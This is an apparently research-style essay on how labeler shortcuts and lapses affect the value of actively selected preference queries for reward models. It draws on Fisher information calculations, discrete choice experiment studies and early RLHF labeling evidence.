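The hard query lowers accuracy by 10 points for the fresh labeler and 22 for the tired one. This difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve rather than from an interaction, because the hard query multiplies the odds of an error by about 7.4 in both cases. If tired labelers also took more shortcuts when a query was hard, their accuracy might fall to 62%. None of the models that Chew and colleagues fitted has a term for that extra drop.

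This does not necessarily contradict Krosnick's theory. If we read the theory's ratio as the odds of taking a shortcut, doubling the difficulty doubles the odds for everyone, which an additive model can represent. An additive model cannot represent difficulty that raises the odds for only some people, which is the pattern the Gallup results on wording and education suggested. GLAD, a labeling model from 2009, lets item difficulty interact with expertise, but expertise isn't the same as effort on a particular day. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement, also says that these sources can interact.

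Chew and colleagues tested their model on the 500 sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected, and these data could not be used to measure the effect of tiredness. The model's estimate of situational noise compares two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also takes the written reason into account, rather than labels from the same person on different days.

In this study, whether people seem to label hard items worse or better depends on how error is defined. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. When they counted only labels for which people later rejected their own reasons, the odds were about a third lower. Both results follow partly from how they defined ambiguity, since they called an item ambiguous if reviewers had accepted more than one label for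 it.

### Random errors and directional shortcuts

Errors also differ in whether they cancel out. If 30 out of 100 labelers find the mistake in the flawed proof and the other 70 guess, the correct proof should still win by about 65 to 35. If the other 70 all choose the longer proof instead, and the longer proof is the flawed one, the flawed proof wins by 70 to 30.

Shuffling the outputs balances out errors from position, but not those from length or a confident tone. Suppose one answer states a wrong date flatly and another gives the right date after "I think". A labeler who doesn't look up the date may well choose the wrong one, wherever it appears on the screen. Tone is harder to measure than length, so the developer may not notice that labelers favor confident answers.

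Choosing the longer or more confident output is a shortcut if the labeler relied on length or confidence instead of weighing the answers. The shortcut produces a feedback error if careful reading would have changed the choice. But some people may choose a longer answer because they want the extra detail, and Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about how long an answer should be. The labels alone don't show whether a choice was a shortcut or an error.

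The reason a query is hard may affect the kind of error it produces. In Shubatt and Yang's model of two-way choices, trade-offs make people less reliable but do not push them toward either option. When an answer is hard to check or the labeler has no real opinion (a non-attitude), shortcuts are more likely to bias answers in one direction, because the labeler has no judgment of their own and must rely on something else. Ghafouri and colleagues found one sign of this in ratings of harmful content, where less consistent labelers also tended to see less harm.

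A shortcut that consistently favors one kind of answer can do harm even when the two answers are almost equally good. A single label that picks the longer of two equally good poems does no harm, but after thousands of such labels the reward model will favor length in the two proofs as well.

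## Why do selection methods favour uncertain comparisons, and what do shortcuts do to their value?

Most active query selection methods estimate how much the reward model would learn from the answer to a query. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this estimate tends to be highest for pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. But if labelers take shortcuts more often on some pairs than on others, the ranking of pairs by how informative they are can reverse. A shortcut of always favouring the longer output does more damage than choosing an answer at random.

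### How much one label reveals about the gap

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely data can pin down an unknown number. Here the unknown number is the value gap between outputs A and B, the data are one label, and p is the chance that the labeler chooses A. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the label's probability and find how fast it changes as the gap grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this slope is 1 − p if the labeler chose A and −p if the labeler chose B.
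2. Square the slope, since a label can be informative in either direction.
3. Average over the two possible labels, weighting each by its probability: p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

The result peaks at 0.25, when p is 1/2 and the gap is 0. Information from separate labels adds up, so with n labels on a pair, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × information per label).

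| Value gap | Chance that the better output wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a typical error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 106 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.149 | 168 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | about 1,400 |

Lopsided pairs provide little information because very different gaps between the outputs produce almost the same labels. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 increases the share of wins from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the share only from 98% to 99%, so it takes many more labels to tell gaps of 4 and 5 apart.

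### Why trade-offs look so informative

Comparing near-copies gives little information even when their gap is 0, because the developer wants to know what makes outputs good in general, not just the gap in one pair. Liu and colleagues account for this in their formula for a reward model that adds up weighted features. The information a comparison gives about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two outputs on that feature.

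Take a reward model with two features, accuracy and warmth, each with a true weight of 1.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in warmth | Value gap | Information about the weight of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| One is more accurate, both equally warm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.42 |
| One is accurate but curt, the other warm but vague | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

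The trade-off is worth more than twice as much as the clear-cut pair and 400 times as much as the near-copies. Yet it scores 0 on Shubatt and Yang's measure of how easy a comparison is, while the clear-cut pair scores 1. The Bradley–Terry model probably overstates the value of such trade-offs, because it has no term for the extra inconsistency that Shubatt and Yang found when trade-offs were strong.

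Some selection methods apply this formula directly, choosing a batch of queries that together give the most information about all the weights. This approach comes from classical experimental design. Liu and colleagues point out that it often relies on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximation is for deep neural networks.

### Ensembles, volume removal and information gain

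A simpler approach is to train several reward models and select pairs on which they disagree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They trained each reward model on a different random sample of the labels, then selected the pairs for which the models' predictions of people's preferences varied most. They called this a crude approximation to measuring a query's value, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

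Volume removal, an algorithm from robotics, keeps a large set of possible reward functions and chooses the query whose answer should eliminate the most of them. It scores a choice between two options as 1 − m² − (1 − m)², where m is the predicted chance of choosing the first option, averaged over all the possible reward functions. The score is highest when m is 1/2.

Information gain uses a different formula:

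information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known

A bit, the unit of information, is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A two-way comparison can yield at most 1 bit, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) describe the selection rule as a search for the question on which the plausible models disagree most.

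A household robot shows how the scores differ. It doesn't know whether its user wants it to move slowly or quickly, and both are equally likely. The first two columns of figures give the chance that the user picks the slower option.

| Query | User likes slow | User likes fast | Disagreement (variance) | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same speed twice | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
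| Slow or fast | 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.71 bits |
| Slow or fairly fast | 95% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.499 | 0.62 bits |

Volume removal rates the pointless query as highly as the best one, and above the useful query in the last row. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. This happens because the score depends only on the average prediction, which can be the same for a user who would toss a coin and a user with a firm preference the robot doesn't know yet.

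Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which usually stops at another high-scoring query before it finds the useless one. Even then, the options in that query are often nearly the same. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) use information gain instead in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. They also warn that a batch of only the top-scoring queries will include many similar ones, so the answers will repeat each other.

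### When the model is undecided but the person is not

Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty, so using it to select queries avoids those the person is expected to be unable to decide. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the user's favourite. The robot could ask the user to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the user can't tell these speeds apart.

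If the user prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 3 and 7 metres per second divides the range at the same point, 5 metres per second. The answer is just as hard for the robot to predict, but the user can easily see the difference. The joke that falls flat is a similar case for language models.

However, information gain methods estimate the person's uncertainty from a formula rather than by observing how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula, and they acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. Under that formula, a question is hard only if the two options are close in value.

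This is a problem for pairs that take a lot of work to check, such as the two ten-page proofs with a gap of 4. If the reward model can't distinguish the correct proof from the flawed one, it gives each a 50% chance of winning. If it could, it would give the correct proof a 98% chance. The information gain is therefore 0.87 bits, close to the maximum. By this formula the query is both informative and easy, even though the labeler has to find the false step on page six.

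Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm can subtract a cost from each question's information gain. The cost can include the time needed to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen, and the algorithm stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. A developer could assign a higher cost to long proofs, but the algorithm would still score them as if the labeler answered as reliably as their value gap predicts.

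### Why developers cannot ask only clear-cut questions

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), by Laidlaw and Russell, studies how to learn what someone values by observing their yes-or-no decisions when they are unsure of the facts. It proves that close decisions are sometimes necessary for this, so developers may not be able to stop asking close questions, even if people answer them badly.

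A doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of a disease is above 30% in effect judges missing a case to be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as treating a healthy person. If an observer sees only patients with a 5% or a 90% chance of disease, the doctor treats only those at 90%, which any threshold between 5% and 90% would explain. The observer learns only that the doctor considers missing a case between 0.1 and 19 times as bad as treating a healthy person. Seeing the doctor's decisions for patients at 28% and 32% would narrow this range to between 2.1 and 2.6.

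To identify the doctor's preference exactly, the observer needs decisions arbitrarily close to the doctor's threshold, so more patients at 5% and 90% would not help. Laidlaw and Russell respond directly to Bıyık and colleagues, acknowledging that the decisions that reveal most about a person's preferences are also harder for that person to make.

This is partly because the doctor in the example never makes a random error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers' errors help to reveal the size of the gap. Close pairs are then useful but not essential, since 168 labels at a gap of 1.5 give as much information as 100 at a gap of 0. But this only works if errors are as frequent as the model predicts, and shortcuts add further errors.

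Some recent methods seek out near-ties. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want the reward model to identify the better output in every pair. Suppose the gap lies between 1 and 5 in one pair and between −0.2 and 0.3 in another. Many existing methods would ask about the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second, because the first pair's range is entirely above zero and the better output is therefore already known.

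Their theory assumes that labels follow a formula such as Bradley–Terry, in which each labeler is equally careful on every query. It also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. A pair with a gap of 0.1 needs about 1,600 careful labels before the estimated gap is twice its typical error, but getting the order wrong loses only 0.1 in value, while ranking the flawed proof above the correct one loses 4.

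There is still a strong theoretical case for choosing queries instead of drawing them at random. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features. It proves that for many ways of drawing random pairs, no method can recover the weights from a reasonable number of labels, even if people never make mistakes. A learner that can choose any pair can recover the weights even from noisy answers. Developers have less freedom, because a language model cannot write a pair of outputs for every combination of features they might want.

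### Adding random shortcuts

Now suppose that labelers sometimes answer at random. The lapse rate, L, is the share of answers to a query that people give without regard to the value gap. If *s* is the chance that a careful labeler picks A, the overall chance is

p = L/2 + (1 − L)s

because half of the lapses go to A by luck. The same formula covers labelers who always choose the first output, as long as the developer shuffles the order. Working out the Fisher information as before, with the lapse rate known, gives

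information = [(1 − L)s(1 − s)]² / [p(1 − p)]

With no lapses, this reduces to the earlier result, *s*(1 − *s*). The next table compares a close query (gap of 0) with a clearer one (gap of 1.5), using made-up lapse rates.

| Lapses | Information from the close query | Information from the clearer query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| 10% on both | 0.20 | 0.107 |
| 40% on the close query, 5% on the clearer one | 0.09 | 0.126 |

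At a gap of 0, a 40% lapse rate reduces the numerator to (0.6 × 0.25)², or 0.0225, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.09. Matching 100 careful labels would take 278 of these. The clearer query is now worth about 40% more than the close one.

The reversal happens because the lapse rates differ. Christiano and colleagues included lapses in their reward model, with a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make some mistakes however large the gap is. But they used the same rate for every query, which makes close queries look relatively better. With 10% lapses everywhere, a query with a gap of 0 keeps 81% of its information, a gap of 1.5 keeps 72%, and a gap of 4 keeps only 23%. Very lopsided pairs lose the most because the size of their gap has to be inferred from how rarely people choose the worse output, and at a gap of 4 about three quarters of those choices would be lapses.

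The minimum lapse rate on the close query that reverses the ranking depends on the alternative query. In each row of this table, the alternative has a lapse rate of 5%.

| Gap of the alternative query | Information from the alternative | The close query is worth less if its lapse rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.173 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.126 | 29% |
| 2.5 | 0.051 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.007 | 83% |

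Shortcuts are therefore a good reason to prefer moderately close pairs to near-ties. They are rarely a reason to ask about pairs with an obvious winner, because a pair with a gap of 4 becomes the better choice only if labelers answer the close pair almost entirely at random.

Lapses can also lower the ranking of pairs that take work to check. For example, suppose the reward model doesn't know which of the two proofs is better, or which is better in a pair of jokes with a gap of 1.5. Without lapses, the proofs are worth 0.87 bits and the jokes 0.31. With a lapse rate of 40% on the proofs and 5% on the jokes, the proofs are worth 0.26 bits, slightly less than the jokes at 0.28.

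Random lapses also bias the reward model if its formula doesn't account for them. The correct proof would win 79% of the labels instead of 98%, and the fitted gap would be 1.3 instead of 4. More labels would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong number. The order would still be right, because random lapses can't turn a majority into a minority, and a true tie would still look like a tie.

Some close queries may be worth keeping even if labelers often guess on them. If the better output wins 82% of the time, the true gap could be 1.5 with no lapses or 2.2 with a lapse rate of 20%. If the outputs win equally often, the gap is 0 in either case. Laidlaw and Russell's threshold is therefore easier to locate near the point where the outputs win equally often, provided that the developer can afford the extra labels and the shortcuts are random.

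### When the shortcut always favours the longer output

Shortcuts that favour length move the balancing point itself. Let *s* now be the chance that a careful labeler prefers the longer output, and let every lapse go to the longer output. The chance that a labeler chooses it is

p = L + (1 − L)s

If the outputs are equally good and the lapse rate is 40%, the longer one wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the labels. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula will then score the longer output higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

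The next table shows the gap the reward model would infer from a very large number of labels if the lapse rate were 40% on every pair. Positive numbers mean the longer output is better.

| True gap | Inferred gap, random shortcuts | Inferred gap, shortcuts favour length |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.32 | −0.36 |
| −1.5 | −0.80 | +0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.85 |
| +1.5 | +0.80 | +2.10 |
| +4 | +1.32 | +4.52 |

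The distortion is largest when the longer output is much worse. If the flawed proof is also the longer one, the reward model still scores it below the correct proof, but by 0.36 instead of 4.

A majority prefers the longer output until it is worse by about 1.61. The two outputs win equally often when 0.4 + 0.6*s* = 0.5, so *s* = 1/6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a gap of ln(1/5), or about −1.61. At that gap, careful labelers would choose the shorter output five times out of six.

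Adding more labelers does not help when shortcuts make the worse output the more likely choice. Suppose the longer output is worse by 1. Careful labelers would choose it 27% of the time, but these shortcuts raise that to 56%. A majority of 101 labelers would then choose it about 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 would almost always choose it.

Active selection can make the error harder to notice. Once the labels for a true tie have split 70–30 in favour of the longer output, the reward model predicts a clear winner, and the algorithm is less likely to select similar pairs. The reward model now rates the two outputs as about equal when the longer one is really worse by about 1.6. If labelers take the same shortcut on those pairs, they will split evenly, which will appear to confirm the reward model's mistake.

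People may take the shortcut less often, though. If a gap of 1.5 is easy to see and the lapse rate falls to 5%, they choose the shorter, better output 78% of the time. The new labels then contradict the reward model and can help correct it. So whether choosing close pairs reinforces a bias towards length depends on which pairs lead people to take the shortcut.

A developer who knew the lapse rate and the direction of the shortcut could subtract its effect. The information from a tie would then be 0.107, slightly more than the 0.09 from random lapses. The harm comes from leaving the shortcut out of the formula, and a developer cannot detect the shortcut from the labels for a single pair.

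### What the conclusions depend on

The size of the reversal depends on the lapse rates, and 40% and 5% are only illustrations. The Gallup polls' figure of about 2% can't replace them because it excludes random picking and comes from short spoken questions.

The way difficulty affects answers also matters. Many models multiply the gap by a reliability number instead of adding lapses. At a gap of 0, a reliability of 0.6 reduces the information to 0.09, the same as a lapse rate of 40%. But at a gap of 4, the better output wins 92% of the time with that reliability and 79% with that lapse rate. A large enough gap makes up for reduced reliability but not for a lapse, because a labeler who hasn't read the proofs won't notice how much better one of them is.

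Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, suggest that people also answer badly when two options are so different that they have little in common, so the closest pairs may not be the most unreliable. In their model, every person has an ideal point, such as a favourite shade of blue, and noise increases with an option's distance from it. Options at distances 1 and 2 are as hard to compare as options at distances 10 and 20. With constant noise, the second comparison would be far easier because its gap would be 100 times as large. Under this model, selecting for information gain favours pairs that are neither too close nor too far apart. Nadagouda and colleagues assume this pattern is typical of people, and the benefit of selecting such pairs depends on whether labelers behave this way.

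People may instead ignore some features and judge the others carefully. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds an attention weight for each feature in each query to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weight for accuracy is 0, accuracy has no effect on the labeler's choice. A labeler who notices only warmth would choose the warm but vague answer every time, rather than guessing at random. But the robot in this method sets the attention weights itself before it asks, so they are assumptions about what the person will notice.

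All these calculations assume that labels are independent and take equally long to produce. If labelers rely on the same obvious cue, 100 labels contain much less information than calculated. And if comparing two proofs takes 20 minutes while comparing two jokes takes one, the proofs provide 0.04 bits a minute and the jokes 0.31, even if labelers never have lapses. The jokes are the better choice only if the reward model can learn what the developer needs from them, and it can't learn which proof is correct from any number of labels on jokes.

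## What happened when researchers asked people statistically efficient questions?

Economists and market researchers chose comparisons for their information value long before reward models existed. They use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ on a list of attributes, such as price. Joel Huber describes one in conference proceedings from Sawtooth Software (2012), a survey software company. People with heart conditions had to imagine choosing between two operations. One took four hours, needed six weeks of recovery and added six months to their life expectancy. The other took two hours, needed one week of recovery and added nothing. Both operations carried the same risks.

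Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much weight people give each attribute. With two options, the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, and an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes, as in the reward model with weights for accuracy and warmth. Researchers also want to learn as much as possible from a limited number of answers, and some have tested whether people answer the more informative questions worse. Among studies that don't use AI outputs, these come closest to testing active query selection.

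A design is the full set of questions in an experiment. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, compare two designs with this ratio:

efficiency of design 1 relative to design 2 = (det C₁ / det C₂)^(1/p)

C is a table of the information that a design provides about the p weights. Its determinant, det C, summarizes the table in one number, which is close to 0 if the answers would leave some weight almost unknown. Doubling the number of people doubles the information, and the exponent 1/p makes the ratio double too. A design with an efficiency of 50% therefore needs twice as many people as one with an efficiency of 100% to reach the same precision.

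This calculation takes people's reliability as given. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* uses a separate term, response efficiency, which is low when inattention or another feature of the setting adds errors to the answers. A design that improves one kind of efficiency can reduce the other.

### Making the options equally attractive

In *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed how to make designs more efficient through utility balance, which means offering options of similar expected value. The same reasoning applies to Fisher information, which peaks when each of two outputs has a 50% chance of winning. To know which options are balanced, designers have to guess in advance how much weight people give each attribute, much as an active selection algorithm relies on its current reward model.

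Huber and Zwerina weighed utility balance against three other principles: attributes should vary independently, each level of an attribute should appear equally often, and the options in a question should have few levels in common. In five designs, balancing reduced the number of people needed by 10–50%. The savings were smaller but still substantial when the guesses about the weights were badly wrong.

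These savings assume that people answer balanced questions as reliably as other questions. If reliability *r* multiplies the value gap, it multiplies the information from a balanced question by *r*², so we can calculate how far reliability would have to drop to cancel each saving.

| Saving if reliability stays at 1 | Reliability that cancels the saving | Share choosing the better option at a gap of 1.5 with that reliability |
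|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 74% |

So a small increase in errors is enough to cancel a 20% saving. Something like this seems to have happened when Huber and several colleagues added utility balance to the program that writes Sawtooth Software's survey questions. Efficiency improved by 20% with simulated respondents. With real people, the balanced questions were no better at predicting other choices, though apparently no worse either. Huber blames the extra errors people make when a choice is difficult. The result is especially credible because Huber had helped make the case for utility balance.

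### When people answer less consistently

Choice consistency is how closely a person's choices follow one stable set of preferences. In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) tested how it changes with statistical efficiency in 44 experiments on pizzas and holidays. They varied the number of attributes and the differences between the options' levels. People became less consistent as efficiency increased, regardless of the number of attributes. The relationship was still statistically significant when the analysis allowed for differences in people's tastes.

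An efficient design can still be better overall even if people answer it less consistently. If a design is twice as efficient in theory and reliability falls from 1 to 0.8, it still gives about 28% more information, because 2 × 0.8² is 1.28. The 44 experiments are good evidence that efficient designs lower consistency, but whether that loss outweighs the gain in efficiency depends on how large it is.

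The heart study more directly compares the statistical benefit of harder questions with their drawbacks. Each of 225 people answered 12 questions comparing operations, which differed on two attributes in the first six questions, four in the next three, and all six in the last three. In theory, a survey with only two-attribute questions would need about three times as many people as one with only six-attribute questions. Yet answers to the six simple questions predicted 78% of choices between operations that differed on all six attributes, compared with 67% for the six harder questions. Answers to all 12 predicted 81%, so the harder questions still improved prediction.

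Everyone answered the simple questions first, so fatigue may have worsened the later answers, although practice should have improved them. The subject was also unusually upsetting. In early tests, people could not cope with more than two differences at a time.

Huber also describes an experiment on laptops by Keith Chrzan in which some people saw three attributes at a time and others saw all seven. The shorter questions were half as efficient statistically, but predictions based on them were off by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for the longer questions. In other studies, including some of Huber's own, shorter questions led to worse predictions.

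*Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, a 2016 review by Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment by Viney, Savage and Louviere. People answered more randomly when the options were balanced, but their estimated preferences were about the same as with two other designs. This looks more like extra noise than a shortcut that pushes answers in one direction.

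### When people choose by one attribute

A survey on end-of-life care found that people used a systematic shortcut. In the survey, 525 people answered two sets of questions about care plans. The first set had eight questions from a 100% efficient design, which used only the top and bottom levels of each attribute. The second had four questions from a less efficient design, which required fewer trade-offs.

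In the efficient set, 60% of people used a single attribute to answer all eight questions, usually by choosing the cheapest plan. A third of them, or 20% of the whole sample, broke their rule at least once in the other set. This suggests that some people who could weigh several attributes stopped doing so when the questions were too difficult.

Slips, where people break their rule by accident, probably don't explain the whole change. Sixty percent of the sample got through eight questions without a slip. If people slip at the same rate in both sets, at least 77% of that group (the square root of 0.6) should get through four more. Slips would then lead at most 23% of the group to break the rule, but a third of them did.

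However, the experiment used only one pair of designs, and the designs differed in more than efficiency. The first set paired extreme levels, and a very large difference in price can be a good reason to choose by price. Some people may also have chosen the cheapest plan to avoid thinking about dying. Two thirds of the people who followed a rule kept to it in both sets, perhaps because they cared most about cost.

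Someone who always chooses the cheapest option is perfectly consistent, like a labeler who always picks the longer output. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for people whose choices all fit a single set of weights on the attributes, using surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas, each with 32 or 33 designs. Such people were more common when the options in a question differed on more attributes, even after adjusting for how often random answers would fit. The extra differences may have made the choices easier or led more people to follow a simple rule, but the choices alone don't show which.

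### Letting the amount of error depend on the question

If some questions produce more errors than others, a statistical model can try to account for this. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, measure the complexity of a question by its entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely to win:

entropy = −Σ Q ln Q

Q is each option's chance of being chosen, and Σ means adding up over the options. With two options, the entropy is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.48 at a gap of 1.5 and 0.09 at a gap of 4. Swait and Adamowicz then let reliability depend on entropy:

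reliability = exp(θ₁ × entropy + θ₂ × entropy²)

Swait and Adamowicz estimate the two θ's from people's choices. If both are 0, reliability is 1 for every question, as in the standard model. They expected reliability to be lowest at medium complexity. Almost anyone can spot an obvious winner, and they argue that when options are nearly equal, people's perceptions of their value will be nearly equal too.

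They tested the model on ten data sets, four with real choices and six with hypothetical ones. In eight of the ten, they rejected the assumption that reliability was constant. The estimated θ's imply very different effects across data sets, as these four examples show.

| Choices | Highest possible entropy | Entropy at which reliability is lowest | Reliability at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt (real purchases) | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
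| Orange juice (hypothetical) | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Moose-hunting sites (hypothetical) | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Campsites in the Atlantic region (hypothetical) | 1.79 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

In all four, reliability is lowest at an entropy well below the maximum. If this also held for labelers, they would be least reliable on pairs other than the near-ties that selection methods tend to favour. But the model provides little evidence about near-ties, because it multiplies the gap by reliability, so reliability has almost no effect when the gap is close to 0.

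Like information gain, entropy doesn't measure the effort of checking, so the model would predict that choosing between the two ten-page proofs is easy. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, researchers asked people how hard they had found each choice, and the usual measures of complexity did not fully explain the answers.

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, also relate the variance of people's errors to complexity, but they measure complexity by features of the question, such as the number of options. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, DeShazo and Fermo found that the error variance first fell and then rose as they added options. Their estimates of what people were willing to pay also changed with how the options' attributes were correlated. Another study found no significant difference in error between two-option and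 three-option questions. Most preference queries have only two outputs, so correlations between attributes probably matter more for labeling than the number of options.

### Experiments in which efficient designs did well

Bliemer and Rose (2011), also in the review by Ribeiro and colleagues, found that an efficient design gave more precise estimates than one in which the attributes varied independently. They suspected that the efficient design's questions might still produce more errors, because the other design contained more options that were worse in every way and therefore easy to reject. So people may answer efficient questions less reliably and still provide more information.

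*Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomized trial by Kinter and colleagues with patients who had schizophrenia. The patients' estimated preferences did not differ detectably between an efficient design and one with independently varying attributes. This is evidence against a strong directional shortcut, in a group that might find hard questions especially tiring. But two designs can give the same average estimates with different amounts of noise.

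People may also take more care when options are close. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, cite a 2000 study by Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel, who suggest that people spend longer on balanced choices and therefore make fewer errors. Hauser and Toubia's own data suggest the opposite, but their questions asked how much people preferred one laptop bag to another. They randomly assigned 80 people to questions that a program chose for balance, based on each person's earlier answers, and 88 to a fixed set. Response error was 16% larger in the group whose questions were chosen for balance.

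Hauser and Toubia do not extend this finding to questions that only ask which option is better, where in their view balance appears to help. On a rating scale, balance doesn't have the same statistical advantage, because a clear preference also gives a precise answer.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers caused another problem in their simulations. A program that searches for the closest pair tends to pick one that looks close only because of errors in those answers. This made the estimated weights too large, and small weights were inflated the most in proportion to their size. A method that adapted simple choices to each person did not show this bias.

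Johnson, Yang and Mohamed, also in the Sawtooth Software proceedings, analyzed 29 health surveys by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from the answers and measuring how precise the estimates were. A 25% more efficient design improved precision by only 2.3%, while adding 100 people to a sample of 250 improved it by about 20%. If 25% more efficiency were worth 25% more people, the typical error in the estimates should have fallen by about 11%. Respondents making more mistakes could explain the shortfall, but the surveys also covered different diseases and all used fairly efficient designs, so the effect of efficiency is hard to isolate.

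But more answers can't always make up for a poor design. *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Carson, Louviere and Wasi, 2009) simulated people for whom the value of one attribute depended on the others. A design that used only four of the eight possible products estimated a true weight of 0.50 as 0.15 on average. With all eight products, the average estimate was 0.51. Repeating the questions from the smaller design would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. The simulation doesn't include people taking shortcuts, but it shows the danger of choosing questions only because they are easy.

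These studies may disagree partly because they use "efficient" in different senses. Designers can get more information by making the options differ on more attributes, which creates more trade-offs. If they have guesses about the weights, they can also make the options closer in value. The evidence that efficiency harms answers is stronger for questions with many trade-offs, such as those in the heart study. For questions whose options are close in value, the findings range from a net gain to no gain, and none of these experiments with simple choices shows a clear net loss.

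### From product attributes to AI outputs

These experiments show that the reliability of people's answers can depend on the question. A labeler weighing accuracy against warmth faces much the same problem as a patient weighing a longer life against a longer recovery.

But the patient can see the length of the recovery on the screen, while the labeler has to work out which answer is more accurate. Listing the attributes removes that work, and researchers can make the task even easier by giving the options the same level on some attributes or highlighting the differences in colour. Even so, *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, which repeated eight studies of this kind, attributes a large part of the variation in people's answers to random noise. Labelers who must also read, understand and check long texts may well make more errors, but experiments with listed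 attributes can't show how many more.

The questions in these experiments also rarely have a correct answer. If someone prefers a cheap pizza, the researcher can check only whether their other choices are consistent with that. A labeler comparing two proofs can be consistent and still be wrong. Finding the flaw in a proof may be valuable enough to justify a harder question, so a design that is too demanding for a pizza survey could still be worth using with mathematicians.

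Shortcuts are easier to find when the researcher has listed the attributes. In the end-of-life survey, price was a listed attribute, so the researchers could see who always chose the cheapest plan. A cue in an AI answer, such as a confident tone, isn't on a list like that. Survey designers can also vary price independently of quality to estimate the effect of each. In AI answers, length and useful detail often occur together, so their effects are harder to separate.

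## Are human labels of AI outputs worse on hard comparisons?

People agree less about which of two AI outputs is better when the outputs are close in quality, and they seem to change their own minds more often. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this even for careful labelers. To show that hard comparisons get worse labels, a study has to separate the effect of the work a comparison takes from the effects of close quality, ambiguity and differences in what labelers value. Some studies rule out one of these other explanations, but none rules out all of them.

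### Early evidence from OpenAI and Meta

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI language models to summarise Reddit posts and tracked how often people agreed about which of two summaries was better. The least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same trained model. The most proficient agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a summary from an earlier model with one written by a person.

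That range mixes the labelers' skill with the difficulty of the pairs. The researchers' agreement with each other, about 65% on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, is easier to interpret. If all the pairs in a group had the same value gap, the Bradley–Terry model would produce 80% agreement at a gap of 2.1 and 65% at a gap of 1.2. But a gap of 2.1 with a lapse rate of 29% would also produce 65%, so the lower agreement on hard pairs could come from closer values or from more lapses. Closer values seem more likely here, because all the summaries were short and the hard pairs took about as much reading as the easy ones.

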